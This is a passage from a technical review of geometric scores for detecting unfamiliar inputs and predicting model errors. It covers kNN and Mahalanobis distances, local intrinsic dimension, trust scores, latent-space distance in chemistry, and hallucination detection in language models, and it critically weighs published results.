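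On NINCO, the kNN distance had a lower FPR95 than confidence for 17 of the 21 encoders, with averages of 49.3% for kNN distance and 55.8% for confidence. Confidence had the advantage on near-OOD images with the older ImageNet network, but that ranking doesn't hold for large transformers. The size of the change is uncertain because the two studies use different measures.

Near-OOD images remain difficult for all of them. In the best kNN result on NINCO, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images still accepted 33.7% of the new objects. The study reports results by collection only for the Mahalanobis scores. With unscaled embeddings, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 58% to 84% of SSB-hard, depending on the encoder, and 1% to 38% of the plant photographs.

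A variant called the relative Mahalanobis distance did best on NINCO, with an average FPR95 of 42.8% without scaling. It subtracts an input's distance to the whole training set from its distance to the nearest class, so features that are unusual for every class count less.

SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so an encoder trained on that collection may have already seen classes that count as unfamiliar in the test. Those classes are still outside the 1,000 labels of an ImageNet classifier, but results for such encoders may overstate how well the scores flag objects they have never seen.

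An encoder's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the kNN distance will work with it. A large vision transformer and a smaller one, DeiT3, classified ImageNet with 83.6% and 83.5% accuracy, but the kNN distance had an FPR95 of 34.3% on the first and 47.5% on the second.

### Predicting which encoder will work

The geometry of the training embeddings may predict how well OOD detection works, even if accuracy doesn't. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* looked for such a predictor among measures that need no OOD examples and chose a product of two numbers.

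The first number, m, is the average LID of the in-distribution embeddings, estimated with k = 50. The second describes how the embeddings vary within classes. Take the shared covariance matrix from the Mahalanobis distance, sort its eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and fit a straight line to their logarithms:

ln λ_i ≈ a + s i

The size of the slope, |s|, is large when the variance falls quickly from one direction to the next. Suppose the variance falls from 1,000 to 1 over 768 directions, by the same factor at each step. Then |s| is ln(1,000)/767, or about 0.009, and with an average LID of m = 20, the product m|s| is about 0.18. If the variance fell from 1,000,000 to 1, the product would double.

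Mahalanobis detection tended to work better on encoders with a lower m|s|, for all three variants of the distance that the study tested. This may be partly because dividing by the variance gives some directions enormous weight. In the second example, a deviation of one unit in the last direction counts a million times as much as in the first. Ordinary inputs whose deviations differ slightly can then get very different scores.

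The study also proposes a trade-off in which encoders with low LID need tight classes and those with high LID can work with looser ones. This explanation is less convincing because the study associates a steep slope with tight classes, so the trade-off does not explain why a flatter slope should help at the same LID.

The product m|s| describes an encoder and its training data. It is the same for every new input, so it can't be used to separate good inputs from bad ones. It also doesn't follow that an input with a high LID of its own is more likely to be OOD. The product could help an operator choose between encoders before any OOD examples are available.

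The evidence is preliminary even for that purpose. The study computed about 30 measures on about 20 encoders, and with so many measures, some will correlate well by chance. A test on encoders outside the original group would be more convincing.

The study used the product m|s| to choose how much to scale the embeddings. It divided each embedding z by ‖z‖^β, where ‖z‖ is its length, so β = 0 leaves the embedding unchanged and β = 1 scales it to unit length. For each encoder, it computed m|s| at a range of β and chose the β at the curve's most pronounced turning point. Over 12 encoders, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 35.3% with the chosen β, compared with 36.0% for unit length and 37.2% for no scaling.

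Most of the improvement therefore comes from ordinary scaling. The turning point was also usually a maximum of m|s|, but in the comparison between encoders, those with a lower m|s| did better. The product seems to be related to detection, but its meaning differs between the two uses.

### LID for parts of an image

A self-driving car needs to detect which part of the road looks unfamiliar. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) used LID to improve the detection of unknown objects in semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Its model was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with 19 classes such as road and person.

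The preparation and scoring work as follows:

1. Divide each training image into small, fairly uniform patches called superpixels, each of about 200 pixels, and compute an embedding for each.
2. For every class, keep the 400 embeddings with the lowest LID.
3. Multiply each stored embedding by its own LID.
4. Estimate the LID of a new superpixel from its 400 nearest neighbours in this altered set, and multiply it by the superpixel's average energy score.

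A low product marks the superpixel as suspect. This reverses the usual reading of LID, because the third step moves the reference set away from the normal data. Udayangani and colleagues expect normal superpixels to have a higher LID than unknown ones when LID is measured against this altered set. Multiplying by LID lengthens the stored vectors considerably, so new superpixels probably lie far from all of them. The estimate then mostly reflects distance relative to the size of the neighbourhood, whatever the data's dimension, as it did for the point off the sheet.

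The tests used five collections of road scenes with unknown objects. In this field, the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the pixels belonging to unknown objects. The table gives averages over the five collections.

| Score | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 40.3% | 0.884 |
| kNN distance | 54.5% | 0.776 |
| LID, unaltered reference set | 54.2% | 0.809 |
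| Energy times mean neighbour distance | 38.9% | 0.897 |
| Energy times LID, random reference set | 35.5% | 0.908 |
| SupLID | 33.3% | 0.916 |

LID alone was much worse than the energy score, but it improved the energy score more than neighbour distance did. Choosing the reference embeddings by their LID added only about 2 points over choosing them at random. Most of the gain therefore came from combining LID with the classifier's output.

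The averages don't show how poorly SupLID did on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which contains real objects left on roads. Its false-positive rate there was 50.1%, compared with 41.8% for energy and 21.6% for the kNN distance. The kNN distance did much worse than SupLID on a collection of small obstacles, flagging 63.8% of ordinary pixels compared with SupLID's 2.3%.

Two of these collections, both from the Segment-Me-If-You-Can benchmark, have only 10 and 30 public images. The benchmark's hidden test sets are better evidence because they are larger, with 100 and 327 images. Adding LID lowered the energy score's false-positive rate from 73.0% to 35.5% on the 100-image set and from 15.5% to 11.7% on the 327-image set.

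The benefit is smaller for models already trained to recognise unknown objects. With RPL, the strongest of these, the false-positive rate fell only from 11.7% to 10.4% on the first hidden set and rose from 0.58% to 0.62% on the second. With PEBAL, another such model, adding LID helped on the hidden sets but raised the false-positive rate on both Fishyscapes collections. SupLID is therefore most useful for a model that lacks this training and can't be retrained.

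### LID and likelihood

Some generative models assign a probability density, or likelihood, to every possible image. A low likelihood is an unreliable sign of an OOD input, because models trained on fairly complex images often give a higher likelihood to simpler images from another source, even though they never generate such images.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that a region can have a high density but a low probability. A region's probability is its average density times its volume, and in many dimensions a thin region has almost no volume. For example, a region in 100 dimensions with width 1 in 10 directions and width 0.01 in the other 90 has a volume of 0.01^90, or 10^−180. If the model gives this region a probability of one in a billion, its average density is 10^171. A region with width 1 in every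 direction could contain nearly all the probability and still have an average density of only about 1.

At any scale coarser than 0.01, the thin region looks 10-dimensional, so a low LID can identify it. Kamkari and colleagues obtain both the likelihood and an LID estimate from the trained generative model, and an input with a high likelihood is still flagged if its LID is low. They tested the method with diffusion models and with normalizing flows, which turn simple noise into images through reversible steps, and report that it matched or surpassed the best existing detectors built on the same generative models.

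In this setting, low LID is the warning sign, whereas points off the data have high LID. A monitor that flags only high LID would accept the simple images that cause the paradox. Whether to flag high or low LID has to be decided from the application or from labelled examples.

The geometry may be only part of the explanation. *Resultant* (2024), which appeared six months later, still calls the fundamental cause unresolved and reviews several competing accounts. One is that flow models learn how neighbouring pixels relate and largely ignore what the image depicts. An image of a plain wall would then score well because its pixels are easy to predict.

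### Inputs altered to cause errors

Adversarial inputs are deliberately altered to make a model fail, often by changes too small for a person to notice. Ma and colleagues expected such inputs to have a high LID for two reasons. First, an attack can change every pixel independently, while natural images vary in far fewer ways, so the altered image probably leaves the surface on which natural images lie. Second, the image must end up near a different class to change the prediction, so its neighbours probably come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions than any one of them.

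To test this, they trained a detector on three versions of each image: the original, an adversarial version, and one with random noise of the same strength. The noisy versions matter because a useful detector should react to the attack and ignore harmless changes. The training procedure was:

1. Take a random batch of 100 normal images and create the adversarial and noisy versions.
2. Pass all three versions through the network and record the output of every layer.
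3. At each layer, estimate each image's LID from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among the normal images in the batch.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these LID values, with adversarial images as positives and the other two kinds as negatives.

The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers by this count, so the regression received 26 LID values per image. Each estimate is noisy because it uses so few neighbours, but the regression can combine evidence across layers. Increasing the batch size to 1,000 images improved detection further.

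On three image collections and five standard attacks, LID's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.998 and was higher than the baseline's in all 15 comparisons. The baseline combined kernel density, a measure of how closely stored embeddings surround an input, with how much the network's predictions vary when parts of it are switched off at random. Against the attack considered most effective in the paper, LID had an AUROC of 0.989 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.938 for the baseline.

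A detector trained only on the simplest attack still had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.93 on the other four, which suggests that the attacks distort the neighbourhoods in similar ways. On CIFAR-10, LID separated adversarial from normal images best at the final layer and was of little use in the early layers. Noisy images had almost the same LID as normal ones at the final layer, so the detector was responding to more than the size of the change.

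These results do not show that a high LID predicts ordinary mistakes. The researchers discarded every image that the network had misclassified before the attack, so the network had classified all the normal images in the test correctly. They also trained the detector on labelled adversarial examples, which a simple threshold on LID would not have.

Ma and colleagues called their results preliminary because they had used the attacks' default settings. Later work found that LID did not reliably separate adversarial from normal inputs when the attack settings changed or the attacker knew about the detector. The 2018 AUROCs are therefore evidence only about the attacks tested, and LID is not a reliable defence.

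### Speech models

Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues extended the idea to speech recognition in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026). They studied WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two encoders that learn from recordings without transcripts. To 918 short recordings, they added either harmless noise (random noise, babble or a second speaker) or one of two kinds of adversarial change, each at five levels of loudness relative to the speech. They then computed LID at each of the 12 layers.

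Adversarial changes usually raised LID most, but harmless noise raised it too. Babble as loud as the speech raised the average LID in wav2vec 2.0 by 7.5, more than one of the two adversarial changes did at that level. As the added sound got quieter, LID under harmless noise returned toward its value for clean speech, while adversarial changes more often left it raised in the early layers. Ma and colleagues had found the clearest differences in the last layers of their image classifier, so the most useful layer seems to depend on the model.

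The study also compared LID with the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words relative to the length of the correct transcript. Louder noise of any one type generally raised both, but the relation was much weaker across types. In WavLM, a second speaker at full loudness raised LID by 4.6 and the error rate by 100 percentage points, while one adversarial change raised LID by 16.0 and the error rate by 94 points. An LID threshold chosen for one kind of disturbance could easily miss another that causes more errors.

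For harmless noise, both models have the same reported increase in error rate, to two decimals, for each of the 15 combinations of noise type and loudness. Two different speech recognisers are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the figures may contain a mistake. The link between LID and errors needs an independent check.

The LID increases are probably also somewhat inflated, because Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues chose k for each condition from among the values that gave nearly the largest difference from clean speech. With k fixed at 50, the largest increase was 12.4 instead of 16.0, though the overall pattern was similar. They also searched for neighbours among recordings with the same disturbance, so these averages describe the disturbed recordings as a group. A monitor that compares one incoming recording with a clean reference set might give different results.

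To detect attacks, they fitted a logistic regression to the 12 LID values of each recording, with adversarial recordings as positives and recordings with harmless noise as negatives. The AUROC was 1.00 for both models at the loudest level. At the quietest level, where the attacks almost never caused serious transcription errors, it ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, depending on the model and the attack.

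A working system would face a harder task because the study fitted a separate detector for each loudness level, which an operator wouldn't know in advance, and included no clean speech among the negatives. The random noise was also quieter than the adversarial changes at the loudest levels, because its strength was fixed and could only be reduced. This may have made some recordings easier to tell apart.

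## Testing whether the scores predict errors in classifiers and regression models

A score that separates ImageNet photographs from pictures of plants may still be poor at finding the ImageNet photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Some researchers therefore test the scores on the model's errors. A classifier's confidence is already available as a competing score without extra computation, so a distance is only worth adding if it finds errors that confidence misses.

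### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compared the distance to the predicted class with the distance to its nearest rival. Unlike the kNN distance, their trust score uses the labels of the reference set:

1. Within each class, compute the kNN distance of every training example (with k = 10) and drop the examples with the largest distances, which may be outliers.
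2. Find the new input's distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Find its distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

Suppose a classifier labels an image as a cat, the nearest cat image is at distance 0.8, and the nearest image of another class is a dog at 0.4. The trust score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A score below 1 means the nearest neighbour has a different label from the one the classifier chose.

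The trust score is a ratio of two distances, so it doesn't measure how unfamiliar an input is. Distances of 0.10 and 0.12 give the same score as distances of 10 and 12. If an input is very far from all the training data, the two distances are almost equal and the score is close to 1, whichever class the model predicts. An ambiguous digit halfway between the 4s and the 9s also scores about 1, though its kNN distance may be small.

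The Bayes-optimal classifier always picks the most probable label. Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough data and well-behaved classes, a classifier probably agrees with it when the trust score is high and probably disagrees when the score is low. They point out that this doesn't guarantee that the score will detect errors, because even the Bayes-optimal classifier is often wrong about ambiguous inputs.

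In tests on five small datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection used for comparing learning methods, the trust score was consistently better than the classifier's confidence at identifying both correct and incorrect predictions. The tests used a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression trained on each dataset.

The trust score's advantage mostly disappeared on images. Jiang and colleagues tested networks that were 99.1% accurate on handwritten digits, 95.5% on house numbers, 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on CIFAR-100. They computed distances between embeddings from the last layers, and in one version they first compressed the embeddings to 20 numbers. The trust score gave little or no improvement over the networks' confidence, and they describe the CIFAR-100 result as "essentially a negative result". Removing outliers or changing the layer made little difference.

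In another experiment, they trained a network on a small set of digits for longer and longer. The trust score outperformed confidence throughout, but the gap shrank as the network became more accurate. A better network's confidence may already reflect most of the information in the neighbours' labels. Accuracy can't fully explain the pattern, though, because the least accurate of the four image networks gave the worst result.

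A later paper, *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), finds an input's K nearest neighbours in every class, converts their distances to similarities, and combines these with the classifier's output to produce a single score. With ten classes and K = 10, the score uses 100 similarities and ten classifier outputs.

### Why distance may suit regression

An ordinary regression network predicts only a number, such as the energy of a molecule, with no class probability to serve as a measure of confidence. An ensemble provides a substitute by training several networks and measuring the spread of their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout instead measures the spread across repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off. An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much training as a single network, whereas the kNN distance needs only the embeddings of the existing network.

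There is also a geometric reason to expect larger errors at larger distances. Suppose that the true quantity changes by at most A per unit of distance in embedding space and the model's prediction by at most B. If the nearest training example is at distance d and the model's error on it is e, then

error on the new input ≤ e + (A + B) d

because the true value and the prediction can move apart by at most (A + B)d between the two points. With e = 1 and A + B = 4, the error is at most 3 at a distance of 0.5 and at most 9 at a distance of 2.

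This is only an upper limit, so a distant input can still have a small error. The limit also fails if the encoder gives nearly the same embedding to two inputs with very different true values, because no reasonable A exists in that case. Classification has a more basic problem, since a label can change abruptly between two close neighbours or stay the same over a large region with no training data.

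### Distance as an error estimate in chemistry

In *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019) applied this idea and called it latent-space distance ("latent space" is another name for embedding space). They trained a network on 1,901 energies from quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy difference between two electronic states of metal-containing molecules. They took embeddings from the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 units.

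The test set contained 116 molecules from a database of experimentally characterised compounds, chosen to differ from the training data. The mean error rose from 1.5 kcal/mol on the training data to 8.6 kcal/mol on the test set. About half the test predictions were within 5 kcal/mol, and one in ten was off by more than 20 kcal/mol.

Rejecting the molecules with the largest distances lowered the mean error almost steadily. The network could predict 76 of the 116 molecules while keeping its mean error below 6 kcal/mol, or about 30 with a mean error of 3 kcal/mol. With distances between the original chemical descriptors, it could predict only 64 molecules at the 6 kcal/mol level, and no cutoff brought the mean error below 5 kcal/mol.

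A distance has no units of energy, so Janet and colleagues converted it into an expected error. They assumed that errors follow a normal distribution whose variance grows with the distance d:

σ²(d) = σ₁² + σ₂² d

Here σ₁ is the typical error at distance zero, and σ₂ controls how fast the uncertainty grows with distance. For example, with σ₁ = 8 and σ₂ = 4, the standard deviation is 8 at d = 0 and √(64 + 16 × 4) = 11.3 at d = 4. They estimated both constants from about 20 of the test molecules.

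The table shows how often the actual error fell within the range each method predicted. For a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation, the figures would be about 68% and 5%.

| Method | Within one standard deviation | Beyond two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-space distance | 77% | 8% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 44% | 23% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 37% | 34% |

This comparison favours the distance, because only the distance was fitted to errors on the test molecules. If 23% of errors lie beyond two of the ensemble's standard deviations, doubling each of those standard deviations would put the other 77% within one, the same share as for the distance.

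This kind of rescaling doesn't change how a method ranks the molecules. On ranking, Janet and colleagues report that the distance correlated with the size of the error about as strongly as the other two methods did. The evidence therefore supports distance as a less compute-intensive alternative to an ensemble, but not as a clearly better predictor of errors.

For one iron compound, the prediction was off by 33 kcal/mol. The distance-based estimate was 17.2, while the ensemble's standard deviation was only 4.3. For a manganese compound, the prediction was off by 32 kcal/mol, and all three methods missed the error. The distance-based estimate was 9.4, close to the lowest for any molecule in the test.

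Others have since used latent-space distance for regression. In 2021, *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification* included it, alongside distances between molecular fingerprints, in models that predict the properties of chemical compounds. In *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Yu, Ho and Wang (2025) used it for networks that solve differential equations and converted it into prediction intervals with conformal calibration.

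A common way to turn distances into prediction intervals is to divide each error in a calibration set by that input's distance and find the ratio that 95% of the inputs stay below. If this ratio is 3 and a new input has a distance of 0.5, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.5. On exchangeable data, these intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. As with conformal p-values, this holds even if the score is uninformative, so a better test is whether the distance gives narrower intervals than other scores at the same coverage.

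The March 2026 review *Uncertainty Quantification for In Silico Chemistry* describes ensembles and calibration methods as a major direction for predicting molecular properties, so distance has not replaced these older methods in chemistry.

### Removing sparse inputs from image classifiers

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) tests a method called Embedding Density on six ImageNet classifiers. The method accepts a prediction if at least N training images lie within distance L of the input. This is the same as requiring the distance to the N-th nearest training image to be at most L, so the method applies a threshold of L to the kNN distance with k = N.

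Unusually, the distances come from a separate encoder network instead of the classifier under test. The best results for five of the six classifiers came from a version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The reference set was the ImageNet training set.

Kazanskii and Kasianov used three quarters of ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the same classes, to choose N and L, and tested on the rest. They also tested on about 10,000 images from ObjectNet, where all the classifiers were much less accurate.

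They measured how far accuracy rises above its starting level as the system rejects sparse inputs, averaged over coverages from 100% down to 10%. The normalised gain is this rise divided by the gap between the starting accuracy and 100%. The table shows results for DeiT-Base, an image transformer, with the DINOv2 encoder. The mean accuracy is calculated from the published gain, and the last column shows the gain that a perfect ranking of right and wrong predictions would achieve.

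| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Mean accuracy over coverages | Normalised gain | Gain of a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.6% | 83% | 0.449 | 0.81 |
| ObjectNet | 26.9% | 43% | 0.214 | 0.43 |

The gain on ObjectNet looks much worse, which Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute to the classifiers' low accuracy there. The last column shows how strong that effect is. If a classifier labels 27% of the images correctly, even a perfect score can raise accuracy to only 30% at 90% coverage. The distance achieved about half of the possible gain on both collections, but the ObjectNet figure is uncertain because the gain had a standard deviation of 0.153 across three groups of classes.

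The choice of encoder mattered more than combining several. At the same embedding size, DINOv2 had a higher gain than its predecessor, DINO. Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute this to DINOv2's larger and more varied training data, but the two encoders also differ in training method. A greedy combination of encoders did worse than the best single one.

The same distance separated ImageNet from ImageNet-V2 poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59, but using it raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 considerably. The two collections overlap heavily in embedding space, but within ImageNet-V2 the classifier was more often right about images with close neighbours.

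The study's main weakness is that it compares the distance with scores computed from the classifiers' outputs only for OOD detection, not for predicting errors. Ranking the same predictions by softmax confidence would also raise accuracy as coverage falls, perhaps by more. The experiment shows that distance predicts errors better than chance, but an operator who already has the classifier's probabilities can't tell whether the second encoder is worth running.

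### Satellite images

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues compared distance with the model's uncertainty on the same failures. Their encoder was trained on satellite images of 250,000 locations, and an ensemble of networks used its embeddings to map burn scars, floods and landslides. They counted a map as a failure if its F1 score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides. The F1 score is high only if most of the area marked as affected really is affected and the map marks most of the affected area.

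The 64 cluster centres that replaced the stored embeddings gave two distance scores. The first is the distance to the nearest centre divided by the average distance within that cluster, so an ordinary member of a loose cluster doesn't look unusual. The second, the nearest centroid distance deficit, compares the nearest centre with all the others. If d_c is the scaled distance to the nearest of K centres and d_j are the scaled distances to the others, the deficit is

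Σ d_j − (K − 1) d_c

where the sum runs over the K − 1 other centres. An input close to one centre and far from the rest has a high value, and a low value is suspect. Like the trust score, it compares near and far groups, but the groups are clusters instead of classes.

The next table shows the failure rate among the images left after each method rejects half. Ensemble disagreement is the part of the uncertainty that comes from the networks giving different answers.

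| Score | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 33% | 21% | 53% |
| Distance to nearest centre | 23.6% | 21.1% | 55.9% |
| Distance deficit | 18.3% | 22.8% | 52.9% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.7% | 10.8% | 41.2% |
| Decision tree using all signals | 9.0% | 10.7% | 42.5% |

Distance predicted failures only for burn scars. On floods, rejecting the most distant half of the images removed no more failures than rejecting half at random, while rejecting images by ensemble disagreement halved the failure rate. The landslide figures come from 34 accepted images, so one failure changes them by 3 percentage points.

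The ranking for burn scars also depends on how many images the system rejects. At 75% coverage, the distance deficit did slightly better, with a failure rate of 20.3% among accepted images compared with 22.8% for ensemble disagreement. Ensemble disagreement did better at 50% coverage.

The choice of reference set may partly explain the weak results. The cluster centres describe the images used to train the encoder, but the maps came from separate networks trained on far fewer labelled images. A scene can resemble the encoder's training images even if the labelled images include no flood in similar terrain. Distances to the labelled training images would test more directly whether the whole system lacked relevant examples. Replacing the embeddings with 64 centres may also have removed too much local detail.

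### Confidence as a competitor

Jaeger and colleagues made the broadest comparison of how well scores predict classifier errors. Their benchmark includes tissue samples, wildlife photographs and several standard image collections. It covers ordinary test images, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes.

The methods came from fields that had rarely tested them against each other. Some use the classifier's probabilities directly, and others average them over many runs with Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet trains an additional network to predict the probability of the true class. The benchmark also includes methods developed for OOD detection.

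Methods that change the classifier's training are hard to compare fairly. Such a method might lower the classifier's accuracy by adding errors that are easy to spot, which would raise its AUROC for detecting errors even though the system had become worse. Jaeger and colleagues therefore use the area under the risk-coverage curve, which penalises the additional errors.

Plain softmax confidence performed best overall, even though the tests with new classes favour OOD scores. For those tests, the benchmark removes the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, this would remove the 45 errors on familiar inputs that a perfect OOD detector misses. If the 100 unfamiliar inputs belonged to new classes, the detector would then appear to catch every error.

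The best method overall may not be the best for every shift, and the result covers a broad set of scores rather than kNN distance in particular. But more direct tests of distance also found little benefit. Adding a distance to the classifier's own scores made error prediction worse in Gogulapati's tests and only slightly better in Shin and Kim's. Softmax confidence should be the default for a classifier with usable probabilities, and an operator should add a distance only if it improves prediction of held-out errors.

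### Missing evidence for the spectral measures

There is very little direct evidence on whether participation ratio or spectral entropy predicts individual errors, and none of the studies above tests either measure against a model's mistakes. LID has a little more support, but mainly from averages over whole datasets or groups of recordings.

Both spectral measures may also be only weakly related to errors, because they ignore the input's own position. Two inputs with the same neighbours get the same value even if they lie on opposite sides of a class boundary. It is unclear, too, whether a high or a low value should count as a warning, since an ambiguous input between two tight classes can have a low participation ratio and an input from a varied class that is hard to learn can have a high one.

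A self-published 2026 report tested seven other simple features of the neighbourhood, including the spread of the neighbours' distances, and found that they raised explained variance by 3.8% on borderline inputs and 0.8% on safe ones. The report is unreviewed, and its author submitted it to a forum that rejected it.

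## Using the signals on language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for every token at every layer. A 20-token answer from a 32-layer model therefore produces 640 vectors, whereas Sun and colleagues took a single vector per image from their classifier. The operator has to choose one token and layer or combine several vectors. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out that answers of different lengths also produce different numbers of vectors, which makes it hard to represent the answers in the same format.

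Choosing a reference set is also difficult. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, note that the training data of general-purpose models is extremely large and usually not public. Even if researchers had the data, an input's closeness to it would be weak evidence of a correct answer, because a model can do badly on some of the tasks it was trained on. Researchers instead build reference sets from the model's own answers to a collection of questions, sometimes keeping only the correct answers.

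An ordinary question can also get a false answer. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) asked a Llama-2 model who played the title role in the Flint films, and it answered John Cusack instead of James Coburn. Fluent but false statements like this one are called hallucinations. The question's embedding may well lie among those of questions that the model answers correctly.

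### Scoring the prompt or the answer

A monitor can score the prompt before the model writes anything, usually from the embedding of the last prompt token. This leaves time to refuse the request or send it to another system. But a model that samples its words at random may answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time, and the prompt's score is the same both times. Prompt scores are therefore better suited to recognising unfamiliar or harmful requests than to checking facts.

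A score computed from the answer can differ between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. However, the system has to generate the answer first, and computing the score also requires the model's internal vectors. Companies that offer models only as a service usually don't provide these vectors, so their users have to embed the text with a separate encoder. That encoder's vectors describe the text but not what happened inside the model that wrote it.

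### Local dimension and false answers

Yin and colleagues scored answers by their LID. They used the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, with about 7 and 13 billion parameters, and treated a high LID as a warning:

1. Let the model answer 2,000 questions from one dataset, and store the embedding of each answer's last token at a chosen layer.
2. For each answer, find the 500 nearest neighbours among the other answers.
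3. Estimate the LID from the distances with the Levina–Bickel formula.
4. Correct the estimate for uneven density.

The last token is a natural choice because its embedding can include information from all the tokens before it. The layer was chosen by adding up the LIDs of all the answers at each layer and taking the layer after the one with the highest total. Neither the score nor the choice of layer requires knowing which answers are correct.

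Uneven density makes the LID estimate depend on the size of the neighbourhood. The corrected method computes LID for a range of neighbourhood sizes, fits a curve to the estimates, and extends it to a radius of zero. If the estimates were 12, 11 and 10 at radii of 1, 2 and 3, a straight line would give 13 at radius zero.

The questions in TriviaQA and HotpotQA come without supporting text, while those in CoQA and TydiQA come with a passage. The main method for comparison was semantic entropy, which samples ten answers to each question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. The table shows AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

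| Dataset | 7B, LID | 7B, semantic entropy | 13B, LID | 13B, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.690 | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| TydiQA | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.759 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.775 | 0.736 |
| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.749 | 0.708 |
| Average of these four | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.736 |
| TriviaQA, five examples in the prompt | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
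| HotpotQA, five examples in the prompt | 0.729 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.781 |

LID did better on all four datasets and needed no extra samples. The correction contributed only about 0.01 of the average AUROC. However, the advantage almost disappeared when the prompt included five solved examples, and semantic entropy did slightly better on HotpotQA with the 13B model. Simpler entropy measures also beat semantic entropy on some datasets. LID's average lead on the 13B model falls from 0.028 to 0.017 when it is compared with the best of the three entropy measures for each dataset.

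The score is also unlikely to measure anything local. The 500 neighbours are a quarter of the dataset, and the AUROC kept rising as the number of neighbours approached the size of the dataset. At that scale, LID probably reflects how far an answer lies from all the others, as with the point off the sheet. If so, the kNN distance might work about as well, but the study doesn't include it.

### Do false answers mix human and model text?

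Yin and colleagues suggest that truthful answers are closer to natural human language and so have a simpler structure. An invented answer follows a human-written prompt but comes from a different distribution, and they expect the mixture of the two to have a higher dimension.

To test this, they gave the model the first part of a correct answer and let it write the rest, producing a mixed answer. Given "James", for instance, it continued with "Garner". In all five printed examples, the last token had a higher LID in the mixed answer than in the human answer or the model's own wrong answer. For the Flint question, the LID was 7.0 for the mixed answer, 4.8 for the human answer and 5.1 for the model's own.

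But all five mixed answers were also false, so we cannot use them to separate the effect of mixing from the effect of being wrong. A better test would include mixed answers that the model completes correctly. The hypothesis also has to explain why the model's correct answers have a low LID, since they too are model text after a human prompt.

In another comparison, human answers had lower LIDs than the model's wrong answers at every position in the text. The reference set consisted of complete correct answers, which may have favoured the human answers.

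The main result is a correlation across questions, so it doesn't show that LID detects falsehood itself. Wrong answers come more often from hard questions, and hard questions may differ in topic or wording. A score that responded only to those differences would still have an AUROC above 0.5. At an AUROC of 0.746, a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower LID than a randomly chosen correct one about a quarter of the time.

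The correlation seen across answers also doesn't hold across models. As Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to follow instructions, its average LID tended to rise with its accuracy, whereas Yu and colleagues found that vision models with a lower LID generalise better.

### Tests on newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and there appears to be no direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest test is an unreviewed student project, *When the Manifold Bends, the Model Lies* by Cassim, Yun and Perez, which covers ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. It scored prompts instead of answers and used embeddings from a separate encoder, so a negative result would not refute Yin and colleagues.

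For each of 449 prompts, Cassim and colleagues computed local intrinsic dimension (LID), the average distance to the ten nearest prompts, and two other measures. In a regression on all four, neither LID (p = 0.98) nor the neighbour distance (p = 0.48) was a significant predictor of hallucination. Distance from the average prompt was significant, but prompts farther away led to fewer hallucinations, the opposite of the pattern a distance-based monitor relies on. The p-values are too low, because the regression has 3,680 rows and so must count many prompts several times.

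Among the factual questions alone, wrong answers had an average LID of 123, compared with 18 for correct ones. This is weak support for LID because each estimate uses only two neighbours, so a few extreme values could produce the whole difference.

The type of prompt mattered far more than its geometry. Some prompts asked about things that don't exist, such as the head of an invented company, while others asked for well-known facts. Prompt type alone gave an AUROC of 0.955, and adding the geometric measures raised it to 0.971.

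### Which token and which layer?

Newer work supports using a middle layer but casts doubt on using the last token. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on each layer's embeddings to recognise hallucinations. The best layer was always in the middle of the network, but its exact position varied considerably between models and datasets.

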